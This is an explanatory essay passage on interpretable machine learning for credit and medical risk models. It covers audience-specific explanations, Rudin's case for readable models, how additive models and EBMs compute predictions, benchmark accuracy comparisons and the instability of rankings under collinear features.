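### One result, three readers

Suppose the lender also explains one refusal, using the model that made it, and finds the same pattern, with late payments clearly first and the other two features too close to order. Suppose also that a hospital finds this pattern for a patient, with kidney function first and blood pressure and heart rate tied. The results could be worded like this:

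- **For an engineer:** "Over 25 retrained models, late payments rank first (0.40) and utilisation (0.31) and debt ratio (0.30) are tied, but we expect about 18% of single models to put utilisation above late payments."
- **For a clinician:** "This patient's estimated risk is high mainly because of poor kidney function, while low blood pressure and a fast heart rate each raised it by a similar, smaller amount."
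- **For an applicant:** "We refused your application mainly because of late payments, and also because you use a large share of your available credit and your debts are high for your income."

The applicant's sentence gives three reasons because a list of two would arbitrarily omit one of the tied features. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends describing tied features as "interchangeable contributors". That description may help an engineer decide which features to keep, but it could mislead an applicant who can change one feature more easily than the other.

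### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones afterwards. Rudin points out that if an explanation matched a complex model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches only 90% of the model's predictions, it is wrong for a tenth of the people it describes, and nobody can tell which ones.

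This objection is strongest against methods that imitate the model, such as LIME. An exact SHAP value doesn't imitate the model, and it can correctly measure what it was designed to measure. But it reduces a feature's role across thousands of splits to a single number, which leaves out most of what the model does.

Rudin also argues that complicated models make human error more likely. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of entries, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain at least one mistake. On data from one Florida county, a three-rule model based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

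Accuracy is the most disputed part of the argument. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, especially when the data are tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more.

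Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that if many different models predict an outcome about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. The variety that makes rankings change after retraining would then also make a good readable model easier to find. This argument is plausible but unproven, and some datasets may have no accurate simple model.

A credit-scoring competition supported Rudin's view. In 2018 FICO asked entrants to build a complex model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a recognition prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the complex ones.

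Rudin suggests banning complex models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more expertise and computing time to build, and that a rule applied too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful models.

### How an additive model works

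An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. For a lender, the formula is

log-odds of default = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β is a starting value and each f is the curve for one feature. Suppose an applicant has these values:

| Term | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.2 |
| Three late payments | +1.2 |
| Utilisation of 80% | +0.6 |
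| Income of $60,000 | −0.2 |
| Total | −0.6 |

A total of −0.6 means a 35% risk of default. The table is the model's entire calculation, so it contains no sampling or approximation error. It also makes the effect of a change easy to calculate. If the utilisation curve is −0.1 at 30% utilisation, paying the debt down to that level would lower the total to −1.3 and the predicted risk to 21%.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds these curves from small decision trees. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes how the program fits a small tree to one feature, updates the remaining errors, moves on to the next feature, and repeats the cycle many times. Each tree makes only a small correction, so the order of the features has little effect. In ordinary boosting, by contrast, one collinear feature can be favored early and stay favored. Finally, the program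 adds up each feature's trees to form its curve.

An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features, which analysts can draw as heat maps. A pair term could show that high utilisation raises risk more for borrowers with late payments. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that explanations of single predictions remain exact, because each prediction is still a sum of visible terms.

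A lender that uses an additive model still has to choose a reference for its refusal notices. Adding 1 to the whole utilisation curve and subtracting 1 from the starting value leaves every prediction the same, so a contribution of +0.6 means little until the lender compares it with another applicant's.

### How much accuracy is lost?

*TabArena* (2025) compared many types of model on 51 datasets. The table gives the AUC of single tuned models on five datasets about credit or health. The last column uses the best of three boosting programs, which slightly favours boosting.

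| Dataset | Records | Linear model | EBM | Best boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit-card default in Taiwan | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 768 | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.838 |
| Diabetes patients in 130 US hospitals | 71,518 | 0.648 | 0.662 | 0.671 |

In the two large credit datasets, the EBM's AUC was 0.002 lower than the boosted trees'. This means the boosted trees would correctly order about two more of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The gap is larger in the German dataset, but scores there typically varied by about 0.02 between test splits. The linear model did much worse in both large datasets, so a lender that wants a readable model may lose accuracy by choosing the simplest kind.

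The EBM loses more accuracy on other tasks. Its typical error was 18% higher than that of the best boosted trees when predicting diamond prices and 47% higher when predicting aircraft wing noise. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models perform worse when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. A hospital can't assume its own data will behave like the five datasets in the table.

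Boosted trees are also no longer the strongest competitors. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that train on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones, and can then predict on a new dataset without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model scores 1,676 on TabArena's rating scale, where a standard random forest scores 1,000, yet ranks only 11th of 99 methods. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead means a model should win 91% of comparisons.

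However, the ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much. On TabArena's credit-card data, an early foundation model called TabICL had an AUC of 0.788, only 0.005 above the EBM. Newer foundation models may have a larger advantage.

Foundation models can also help people improve readable models. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used the foundation model TabPFN to find important combinations of two or three features, then added four of them to an EBM. They ranked six models by average error on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 records and fewer than ten features. The EBM had an average rank of 2.3, behind TabPFN at 1.6 but ahead of the boosting program XGBoost at 3.3. Each added combination makes the model harder to read, and an effect that depends on three features is difficult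 to draw.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and choosing a complex one only if the gain is "both significant and relevant". A lender can judge relevance by counting the defaults and wrongful refusals each model would lead to at its own cutoff. If a complex model would identify many more dying patients, a hospital has good reason to use it and do the extra checks.

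### Collinear features are a problem for readable models too

Suppose a lender measures utilisation and debt ratio on the same scale, and the two are almost always equal. A score of 3 × utilisation + 1 × debt ratio will be nearly the same as a score of 1 × utilisation + 3 × debt ratio. Both models are easy to read, but their weights lead to opposite conclusions about which feature matters more.

*The Attribution Impossibility* shows that in linear models, the variance of the difference between two coefficients has a lower limit proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the features. That limit is 10 times as high at a correlation of 0.9 as at zero, and 100 times as high at 0.99. An EBM cycles through the features during training, so it will probably split the credit between correlated features instead, and one strong effect may look like two modest ones.

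A readable model therefore gives faithful explanations, though its feature ranking may still be unstable. The lender can state exactly why its model refused an applicant, but it has to retrain the model to check that the ranking holds before claiming that utilisation matters more than debt ratio for borrowers in general.

Readability also has a practical limit. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. An additive model with 79 features has 79 curves, and a person who checks each curve separately could overlook a fault spread across several.
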